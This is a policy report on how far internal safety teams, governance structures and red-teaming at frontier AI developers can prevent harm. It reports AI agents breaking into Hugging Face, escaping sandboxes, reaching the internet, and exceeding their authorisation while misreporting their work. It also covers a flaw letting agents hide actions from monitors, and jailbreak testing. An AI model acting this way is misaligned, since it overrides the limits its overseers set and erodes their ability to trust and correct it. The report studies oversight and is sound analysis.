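# How far internal safety teams, red-teaming and compliance can safeguard frontier AI

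## What do AI companies do inside to keep their models safe?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known; Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon are also frontier developers or close to it. Their models answer questions, write software and increasingly work as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code terminal. A model that can troubleshoot a laboratory procedure may also help someone make a biological weapon, and one that finds flaws in software may help someone break into a hospital's network. An agent may also do damage without being asked to.

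The developers' own staff do most of the work of judging these risks. They test the models, build the protections and advise on release. They also write the safety framework, a developer's published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic issued its first in September 2023 and still describes it as voluntary in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

This report examines the thesis that internal safeguards are necessary but cannot be the main safeguard. Internal safeguards are the staff, tests, rules and technical controls that a developer pays for and can change by its own decision. The main safeguard is the one that determines the outcome when the others fail, or when the company badly wants to go ahead. Someone can accept this thesis and still think safety staff are competent and sincere. The dispute is over whether that is enough when one company employs the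 testers, owns the model and earns the revenue from it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, makes a harsher claim. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he has sued OpenAI, alleging an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

### Who does which job

Alignment researchers try to make a model do what its developers and users intend, including in situations that its training never covered. Dangerous-capability testers examine what the model could already do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own. They use evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. At OpenAI, a Preparedness team has been responsible for this work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

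Other staff build the safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts these safeguards by the claim each is meant to support. One claim is that malicious users cannot get dangerous help from the model because it refuses, even under attack. Another is that monitoring will catch such users before the harm grows too large, and a third is that only trustworthy people get access. Employees or hired outsiders test such claims by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail before others do.

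Security engineers guard the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's controls. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists measures that include encryption, staff screening, and requiring several people to approve access. Engineers also have to prevent the model itself from getting out, so OpenAI runs its models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and restricts outgoing connections by default.

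Lawyers and compliance officers connect this work to legal requirements. At OpenAI, their main product is that same governance framework, which the company intends to use to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It covers much smaller harms than the Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it involves thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A risk can therefore fall under the compliance programme but be too small for the Preparedness Framework, which governs release.

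Internal audit is routine in banks and listed companies but hard to find in AI companies. Internal auditors examine how a company governs itself and report directly to the board, not to the managers whose work they examine. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish audits of the model from audits of the systems around it (access controls, logging, incident response) and audits of governance (who may hold back a release, who may override whom). They found plenty of outside testing of models and many security certificates, but little evidence that anyone was checking company-wide governance or whether developers complied with their own safety frameworks.

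### From training run to release

OpenAI's procedure, as applied to its model Astra, shows how these jobs fit together. In 2026, Astra became the first model the company placed at the top level of its cybersecurity scale. The rules described here come from OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which the company was rewriting by the following summer, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

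The procedure starts with choosing which risks to look for, before any particular model exists. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. A risk is included only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and if its harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion did not meet these criteria, so OpenAI handles it under other policies.

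Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at Critical creates an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. It commits to halting further development until it has specified what safeguards would suffice at that level. In cybersecurity, one way for a model to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own safety leaders, approves the threat models behind these thresholds and later judges AI models against the thresholds.

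Testing can begin during training. If OpenAI forecasts a severe risk before release, it evaluates a checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model. The testers use a variant that rarely refuses requests and give it the best available tools, since a determined attacker would look for the same advantages. The company treats the score as a lower bound on the model's capability, because better tools or prompts may reveal more capability later.

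Astra's results came in over a few days in early August. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. On 1 September, after further evaluations, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. The gap between the two statements exists because some tests can show that a model is below a threshold, but, as OpenAI concedes, a high score on them does not prove that it is above. The company has therefore sometimes taken the cautious approach of treating a model as having crossed a threshold just because it could not rule that out.

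When automated scores leave doubt, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for "deep dives", OpenAI's term for red-teaming by human experts, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations. One kind is expert probing, which OpenAI distinguishes from red-teaming because it measures how useful the model is instead of attacking a particular safeguard. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), specialists did this for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 by running their own biological scenarios from start to finish on a model that answers any request. They then scored how much the model would help a novice and how much it would help an expert like themselves. These outside specialists supply evidence but have no vote. OpenAI chooses when to invite them and offers to pay them regardless of what they find.

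The evaluation results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for more evidence, considering both the test scores and the quality of the tests. If it finds that the model has crossed one, staff compile a Safeguards Report. This sets out how harm could occur, which protections address each route to harm, how well they work, what risk remains, and where information is limited. OpenAI requires the report to consider malicious users separately from misaligned models, which cause the harm themselves. To test the protections, developers can use internal teams, external red-teams, researcher access programmes and bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists all of these as possible methods.

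The group then recommends deployment, asks for further tests, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes stronger ones or a narrower release. It also considers what other companies have already released. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI must say publicly that it is lowering them, stay more protective than the rival, and avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk.

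The safety experts' formal role ends with that recommendation. OpenAI's executives make the decision and may reject the advice. The Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, though having that power does not mean the committee uses it. Its members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Everyone outside the committee with a formal role in the decision works for OpenAI.

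Anthropic divides the authority a little differently. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a say in who sits on the board, has been able since April 2026 to request external review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's list of policy changes. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its model adds little to existing risk, both the board and the trust must approve the report, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. This requirement is a firmer check than general oversight, but it applies only in such cases.

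When a developer launches a model, it publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI promises to explain in the card why it decided to deploy the model, but reserves the right to redact information. After launch, classifiers (small models that flag suspicious use), human reviewers and investigators watch for misuse, and a response team handles incidents. At least every six months, the company decides whether its most capable models need an updated risk report under the European rules. OpenAI does this sooner if a serious incident undermines its earlier conclusions.

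All these checks were designed around a release date. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal testing, and the company has since moved some checks earlier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sandboxes, internal deployment (employees use the model for practical work) and external deployment, with a safety review before a model advances. The advisory group has a looser role here than in the 2025 framework. Determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, so some may never reach it.

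OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that the company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

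### What the frameworks have in common

OpenAI's safety framework is fairly typical on paper. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, first proposed such frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that existed at the time and identifies nine recurring elements.

| Element | Policies that contain it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds: levels at which a model would pose severe risk | 9 |
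| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Evaluations that draw out a model's full capability | 7 |
| Set times or intervals for evaluations | 9 |
| Accountability: internal and external oversight | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |

Every company promises safeguards, some form of oversight and a way to revise its policy. Fewer make promises that could stop a launch. Four of the twelve policies contain no conditions for halting development, and five have no commitment to measure a model's full capabilities. Without that measurement, a model can easily stay below a capability threshold. Only the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 (a company in the United Arab Emirates) contain all nine elements. These counts are from December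 2025, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. They also treat a vague clause the same as a precise one, so a policy can include an element without committing the company to much.

### Why rely on insiders at all

The people who built a model know the most about it. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, its staff retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, to learn the worst an attacker could do with it. OpenAI asked outside assessors to review this work rather than repeat it, because few organizations other than the major developers have the necessary infrastructure and expertise. That is a good reason for insiders to run the experiment. But the reviewers found gaps that mattered to the decision to release the model, and OpenAI changed the final procedure in response.

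Internal safety teams also learn from how models are used. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* treats safety as a science that advances through iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and correcting them as problems appear. This approach is hard to fault for ordinary failures, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework exists for harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy, and nobody can learn about those by letting one happen.

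Insiders also have better access to a model. They can open its training data, earlier versions and written reasoning without first negotiating a contract. But a company can share this access. ITPro reported that OpenAI has agreed to give four outside organisations some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and monitoring systems. Outsiders have known less so far because they have had less access, but that is little reason to think the final judgement has to stay inside the company.

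Speed is the best argument for internal safety teams, at least when a model is already running. In September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI exploited a network misconfiguration and reached the live internet. The company's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. No outside body could respond that fast without a place in the company's monitoring operation. Release decisions take longer, though. OpenAI made a firm designation for Astra more than three weeks after its first warning, which is enough time for someone outside the company to review the evidence.

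Companies also have a self-interested reason to prevent harm. A developer whose model causes a disaster can expect lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. To avoid failures, OpenAI has already paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and it acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases. This motive is probably strong for any harm that the company would have to pay for. It weakens as the harm grows, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. The losses that OpenAI defines as severe run to hundreds of billions of dollars or thousands of lives, and most would fall on people who had no part in the decision.

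## Can a safety team stop a launch?

Safety staff at OpenAI can only advise on launches, so to stop one they must persuade executives who are also responsible for revenue and keeping up with rivals. Their chance of success depends partly on how much of the damage from a disaster the company would have to pay for. A short calculation shows that the company's interest and the public's can conflict even when everyone is honest and agrees about the danger.

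### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose an AI model is ready and the safety team asks for more time. Let p be the probability that releasing it now leads to a disaster that the delay would have prevented. A company that considers only its own money will delay when

p × (loss the company bears) > cost of delay

Society bears the whole loss, including the part that falls on strangers, so it wants the delay when

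p × (total loss) > cost of delay

The figures in this example are invented. The chance of disaster is 1%, the total loss is $50 billion, the company's share of that loss is $5 billion, and the delay costs $200 million.

| | Expected loss from releasing now | Cost of delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 1% × $5 billion = $50 million | $200 million | Release |
| Society | 1% × $50 billion = $500 million | $200 million | Delay |

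The company would delay only if p were above 4%, which is the $200 million cost of delay divided by the company's $5 billion loss. Society would want the delay if p were above 0.4%. Evaluations and red-teaming can change the estimate of p, but not the company's share of the loss. If the safety team's tests tripled the estimate to 3%, the company's expected loss would rise to $150 million. That is still less than the cost of delay, so the company would release even if the team's work were excellent.

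Anthropic accepts the reasoning behind this. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it argues that ordinary corporate governance serves the public less well as externalities (costs that fall on people outside a transaction) grow. It thinks AI's externalities may be larger than any before.

The calculation leaves out a good deal. The customers and political goodwill that a developer would lose after a disaster belong in its share of the loss. In the example they would have to be worth more than $15 billion before the company preferred to wait. (Liability law can raise the same number from outside.)

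Delay also withholds benefits from the public. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help the people who repair them. While Astra was still being tested, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted to make it generally available because keeping powerful models to "a chosen few" was a bad strategy, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026). If the delay in the example also cost users $400 million in lost benefits, the total cost of waiting would be $600 million, more than the expected loss of $500 million, and release would be better for society too. But that total overstates the cost to society, because it includes the company's lost sales to rivals, which are hardly a loss to the economy.

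People within a company also have different interests. Many safety researchers took their jobs because they care about the total loss, not just the company's, and they can protest or quit. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking for slower development of the most advanced systems, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. But employees often hold shares, which give them a financial stake in the launch.

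The example's most serious simplification is probably that it treats p as known. Nobody can measure the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If honest estimates run from 0.5% to 5%, the example supports either decision, and people who would gain from a launch can favour the low end without lying. A safety team's influence then depends on who listens to it and what happens to those who disagree.

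### When OpenAI's board tried to use its power

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had lost its confidence. On paper the board was well placed to do this, because its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Altman had helped design that arrangement to keep market pressure away from decisions about powerful AI. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Microsoft, the main investor, pressed for his return, as did venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity. The board gave way, and Altman was back in five days. Two of the directors who had fired him resigned.

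Directors reportedly believed that Altman had misled them, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, and the dispute does not seem to have been about a launch. The episode is therefore weak evidence on whether OpenAI heeds safety advice, but it does show that a board's formal power depends on staff support. Some 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign, and the board could not run the company without them. Several employees known for their concern about safety appear not to have signed, though one of them, Jan Leike, also called on the board to resign.

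Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was set up to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team the same week, less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research.

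OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its compute, and whether it broke that promise depends on the terms. Transformer describes the promise as 20% of the company's total. Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI*, a Romanian report that draws on CNBC, adds that OpenAI was to provide it over four years. On those terms, the company could give the team very little in the first year and still claim to be on schedule. Leike's account shows at least that, even with a famous leader and a public promise, the team could not get the resources it thought it needed. Altman conceded that OpenAI had "a lot more to do".

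Transformer counted eight people known for safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI. It also found that three of the ten research and policy contributors to a December 2023 safety-grants announcement were still at the company. Such counts are suggestive at best, since people leave jobs for many reasons and some of the eight gave none. OpenAI dismissed two of the eight, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted at the time that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

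Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher among the eight, did explain himself, saying he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work). He gave up equity to be free to criticise the company. In June 2024 he and other current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter asking developers not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards and regulators. They would have had less reason to write it if they had had a working way to stop a dangerous launch.

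The reported break-up of the Preparedness team, which OpenAI denies, looks similar, though it is less drastic than the headline suggests. Constantin reports that separate senior staff are now responsible for biological and cyber risk within existing teams, which neither side disputes, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin objects that no single team now has an overview of the risks. OpenAI answers that all these leaders report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. That keeps the overview in one place, but it also makes the company's view of catastrophic risk depend more heavily on one executive.

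### The dismissals of autumn 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the main technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had allowed to examine its records.

Korbak wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). By his account, the only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR. Nobody put this reason in writing or told him what he had said wrong, and talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that researchers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

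Balesni says that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. OpenAI told Wang it was firing her for accessing an executive's email. According to Financial Express, she says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that the IT department didn't remove it when she asked them to after she no longer needed it. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive at once.

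OpenAI gives a different account. It says that a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers described, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that all three researchers had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling was not confined to work with an outside evaluator. The company also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, including continued work with outside assessors. It gave no public details of the violations, and Associated Press (2026) noted that it did not give more specific reasons for the dismissals.

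An outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI had just cause to dismiss the three researchers. A company that holds dangerous technology needs rules on confidential information, and it may have good reasons not to publish evidence against former staff. The researchers have published their version, but they are not neutral either. Either way, investigating an incident with outsiders means sharing sensitive information, and the researchers say OpenAI was still writing its rules for this during the investigation. A safety researcher in that position depends on how the employer later interprets the rules. Whatever protection the law gives whistleblowers, the employer can quickly end a researcher's access to the models. The three say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and if that is true, the damage to internal safety work is the same whether or not the dismissals were justified.

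Wang had also coined "pacing", which the July staff letter used to mean slowing development until safety work catches up. OpenAI used the word in the title of its own announcement a few weeks later.

### The pauses of 2026

That announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), is among the best evidence that safety concerns can stop work inside a frontier developer. Right after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI suspended the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy, and it held back its largest planned training run for longer. OpenAI says the new security work brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimates that the expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing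 power as the models being monitored.

The restrictions on Astra came instead from the August tests, which could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI paused all Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company also slowed the model's development, as the framework requires.

In September OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, after one in training had reached the live internet. A week later it announced it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns the company's researchers had voiced.

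| What OpenAI stopped in 2026 | What prompted it | Had harm already occurred? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running code or internet tools in research clusters (July) | Attack on Hugging Face | Yes | OpenAI cleared each workload in turn |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment (two weeks) | Attack on Hugging Face | Yes | OpenAI resumed after hardening its systems |
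| Largest planned training run | Attack on Hugging Face and early results from Astra | Yes, though not from this run | OpenAI restarted it on 28 August |
| Astra work below the new security standard (from 7 August) | Test results | Not from Astra | Work resumes as it meets the standard |
| Training of the most capable models (11 days in September) | A model reached the internet | A breach, which OpenAI says it contained | OpenAI resumed on 1 October |
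| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra (announced 28 September) | Researchers' concerns about its behaviour | Not from this model | OpenAI had set no public release date when it announced the delay |

OpenAI ordered all of these stops and made every decision to resume. Its announcements use "we" and seldom name the people who decided, so outsiders cannot tell whether safety staff insisted, executives led, or everyone agreed from the start.

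Most of the stops followed an escape or a break-in. Halting after one accident is still useful because it may prevent a worse one. But the decision to delay is hardest before anything has happened, when p is an estimate and the loss from waiting is certain. Only the restrictions on Astra and the hold on GPT-6.1 Astra began with a judgement about a model that had not yet hurt anyone, and both came within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, when the company was already on alert.

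The Astra case supports the companies' view of their own frameworks. OpenAI had written a rule in advance, a test result triggered it, and some work stopped although the model had harmed nobody. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release under its own framework on 1 September and released the model two days later. The launch came 27 days after the first warning. The engineers may have worked fast, but a company eager to ship would also have wanted to finish in about that time, so the schedule alone doesn't show how demanding the review was.

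GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest recorded case of a safety team stopping a launch. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said that the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in telling users what work it had done. It was less "lazy" than earlier models, meaning less likely to give up when it met an obstacle, but the company had to weigh that gain against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so OpenAI would have borne much of the loss from releasing it. The company could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had released less than four weeks earlier. The decision still counts in the safety team's favour, but a harder test would be a model that was popular with customers and dangerous only to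 other people.

How OpenAI decides to resume training deserves as much attention as its decisions to stop. In September it promised to restart only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which left OpenAI to judge whether it had met its own condition. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of the research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the live internet, which OpenAI says it fixed before resuming. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI's own test supports this carefully limited claim.

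OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had restarted training 22 days earlier. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One of these could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Nothing indicates that the restart was reckless, but for those three weeks the public did not know that training had resumed or whether anyone outside the company had checked the repairs.

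Anthropic also halted cyber evaluations and some of its training in 2026, after disclosing in July that its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing. Here too, the company stopped its own work after the harm had occurred.

Staff have gained authority most clearly over work in progress. Under the August rules, a monitoring alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity themselves. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because someone must produce evidence for the run to continue. OpenAI has announced no such rule for launches, where the advisory group makes recommendations and the executives may reject its advice.

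### What the board committee and the trust can do

If executives refuse, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could still delay a release until it is satisfied about safety. OpenAI gave it that power in 2024, when it made the group an independent board committee, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. Altman left the committee that year. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. In late 2025 its three other members also sat on OpenAI's board.

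The attorneys general of California and Delaware have given the committee some outside support. When they allowed OpenAI to restructure as a profit-making public benefit corporation in 2025, the company promised to put safety and security decisions before financial considerations. Kolter sits on the non-profit's board but not the company's, though he may attend all the company's board meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* describes a panel with authority to halt releases. Kolter put it more mildly, saying the committee can "request delays" until the company has taken certain precautions. He added that the 2025 agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

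It is not known whether the committee has used those powers. Kolter declined to say if it had ever halted or altered a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. OpenAI's posts of 18 August and 1 September 2026, on the training pauses and the decision that Astra was safe to release, do not mention the committee, though it may have examined every step. The three dismissed researchers addressed their letter to the committee, among other bodies, and OpenAI's research leaders gave the public reply.

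Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is less directly involved in any single launch. Its five trustees have no financial interest in the company, so they are free to weigh the total loss in the earlier arithmetic. Their main power is to elect and remove the directors who make up a majority of Anthropic's board. They cannot dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which draws on the company's filing for a stock-market listing. An Anthropic spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* in 2023 that the trustees could not remove any other employee either.

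To stop a launch that management wanted, the trustees would therefore have to persuade the board, or replace directors and rely on the new ones to overrule management. OpenAI's 27 days with Astra suggest how much time they might have. The trustees' power to remove directors may influence the board earlier and less visibly, because directors know they have it. It is better suited to correcting a slow drift in the company's priorities than to settling a dispute over next week's release.

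Anthropic's seven co-founders hold the other large block of power. Through a company called Founder LLC, they will control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. The board has a safety and risk committee, made up of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The founders' incentives are mixed. Each holds about 3.6% of the main class of shares before the listing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, but they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. In the filing, Anthropic warns investors that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at their expense. That warning makes a costly delay easier to defend to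 shareholders, but it does not require anyone to order one.

In the trust's original design, stockholders could also change its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agreed, with the required majority rising over time. Anthropic included this provision because the structure was experimental and it might have made mistakes in designing it. But the provision also meant that people with a financial stake in the company could weaken the body meant to be independent of them.

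The trust is not publicly known to have removed a director or delayed a model. Its newer power to request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports could matter more in practice, because the trustees can use it without a fight over the board. After Altman's return in 2023, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought it could. The founders' votes now protect the company from investors better than OpenAI's structure did, but they don't protect the trustees if the founders and staff want to launch.

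## What can red-teaming show before release?

The executives, directors or trustees who decide on a launch depend on what testers have found. Red-teamers can prove that a weakness exists by providing the transcript of a failure. If they find no failures, the safeguards may be strong, or the testers may have needed a different idea, a specialist or more time.

### How an exercise works

The developer first writes a threat model, a description of who might cause harm and how. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists cyber scenarios that include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. The threat model determines what counts as a failure. In biology, for example, OpenAI worries less about a single harmful answer getting past its safeguards, because it expects an attacker to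 need repeated, tailored help at many steps.

The developer picks the testers and decides how much they may see. Four private firms attacked Astra with "grey-box" access, which means they learned which layer of the safeguards had blocked them, information that ordinary users don't get. OpenAI's own red-teamers could also read the company's internal safeguard policies and the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers.

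The firms were looking for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its rules forbid. The most serious are universal, meaning they work on many forbidden requests without a redesign. OpenAI scored each candidate first on how much forbidden behaviour it unlocked, then on how capable the model remained, since a jailbreak that makes the model worse at the task is less useful to an attacker. When testers find a serious jailbreak, the developer adds a fix, then retries the original attack and variations on it. Engineers also rerun old attacks on each new model, in case a fixed weakness has returned.

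In manual red-teaming, people write the attacks and adjust them as the model responds. This is slow, but a person can follow a hunch. Expert red-teaming uses specialists, such as virologists who can judge whether a dangerous-sounding answer would work in a laboratory. In automated red-teaming, another AI model generates the attacks. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated testing of Astra took 200,000 hours of computing on a specialised chip, or about 23 years on a single chip. This estimate covers only the computing used by the model under attack. Even a large number of automated attacks can lack variety, because the attacker may keep returning to methods that worked in its own training. As a partial check, OpenAI used an attacker that had played no part in training Astra to write half of one set of test prompts.

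The four firms, which combined human and automated methods, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI found new ones in its own searches that got the model to help write exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), and staff added protections against them. These jailbreaks may not have met the criteria the firms worked to, or staff may have blocked them before the firms could find them. OpenAI's staff may also have succeeded because they could see more than the firms could.

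### The arithmetic of zero failures

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that each use is independent of the others. The chance that n tests in a row all come out clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that fits a clean record reasonably well, set this chance to 5% and solve for p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of (1 − p) is about −p, so

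p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the testers would have seen at least one failure at least 95% of the time.

| Clean trials in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million similar uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
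| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |

Even 10,000 trials without a failure would leave room for up to 3,000 failures in 10 million uses. That rate might be tolerable if each failure were a rude answer, but much less so if each gave someone real help with a pathogen. To lower the limit to one failure in 10 million uses, testers would need 30 million trials without a failure.

In one of its larger tests, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, had Astra redo the last step of each in a simulation, and used a monitor to grade the results by severity. No run reached the top grade, which covers behaviour that is part of a broader plan against the developer's intentions. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 0.0055%, or about 550 cases in 10 million similar tasks. The next grade down covers actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting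 stored data without asking. Astra had 34 flags at this level, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had 73. Astra did clearly better at this level, but its rate of 0.063% would still produce more than 6,000 such actions in 10 million similar tasks.

Readers can do this arithmetic only if they know the number of trials. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. Zero failures in 50 runs would allow a true rate of up to about 6%, and zero in 5,000 would allow up to 0.06%, but both appear as 0%. The system card also cautions that the test covered only two planted targets, and that a zero there does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reporting standard to make such details routine,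 starting with chemical and biological tests.

The rule also depends on the graders noticing every failure. If they catch only a fraction r of failures, the bound becomes 3/(n × r), so missing half the failures doubles the bound.

### Why the bound fails with real users

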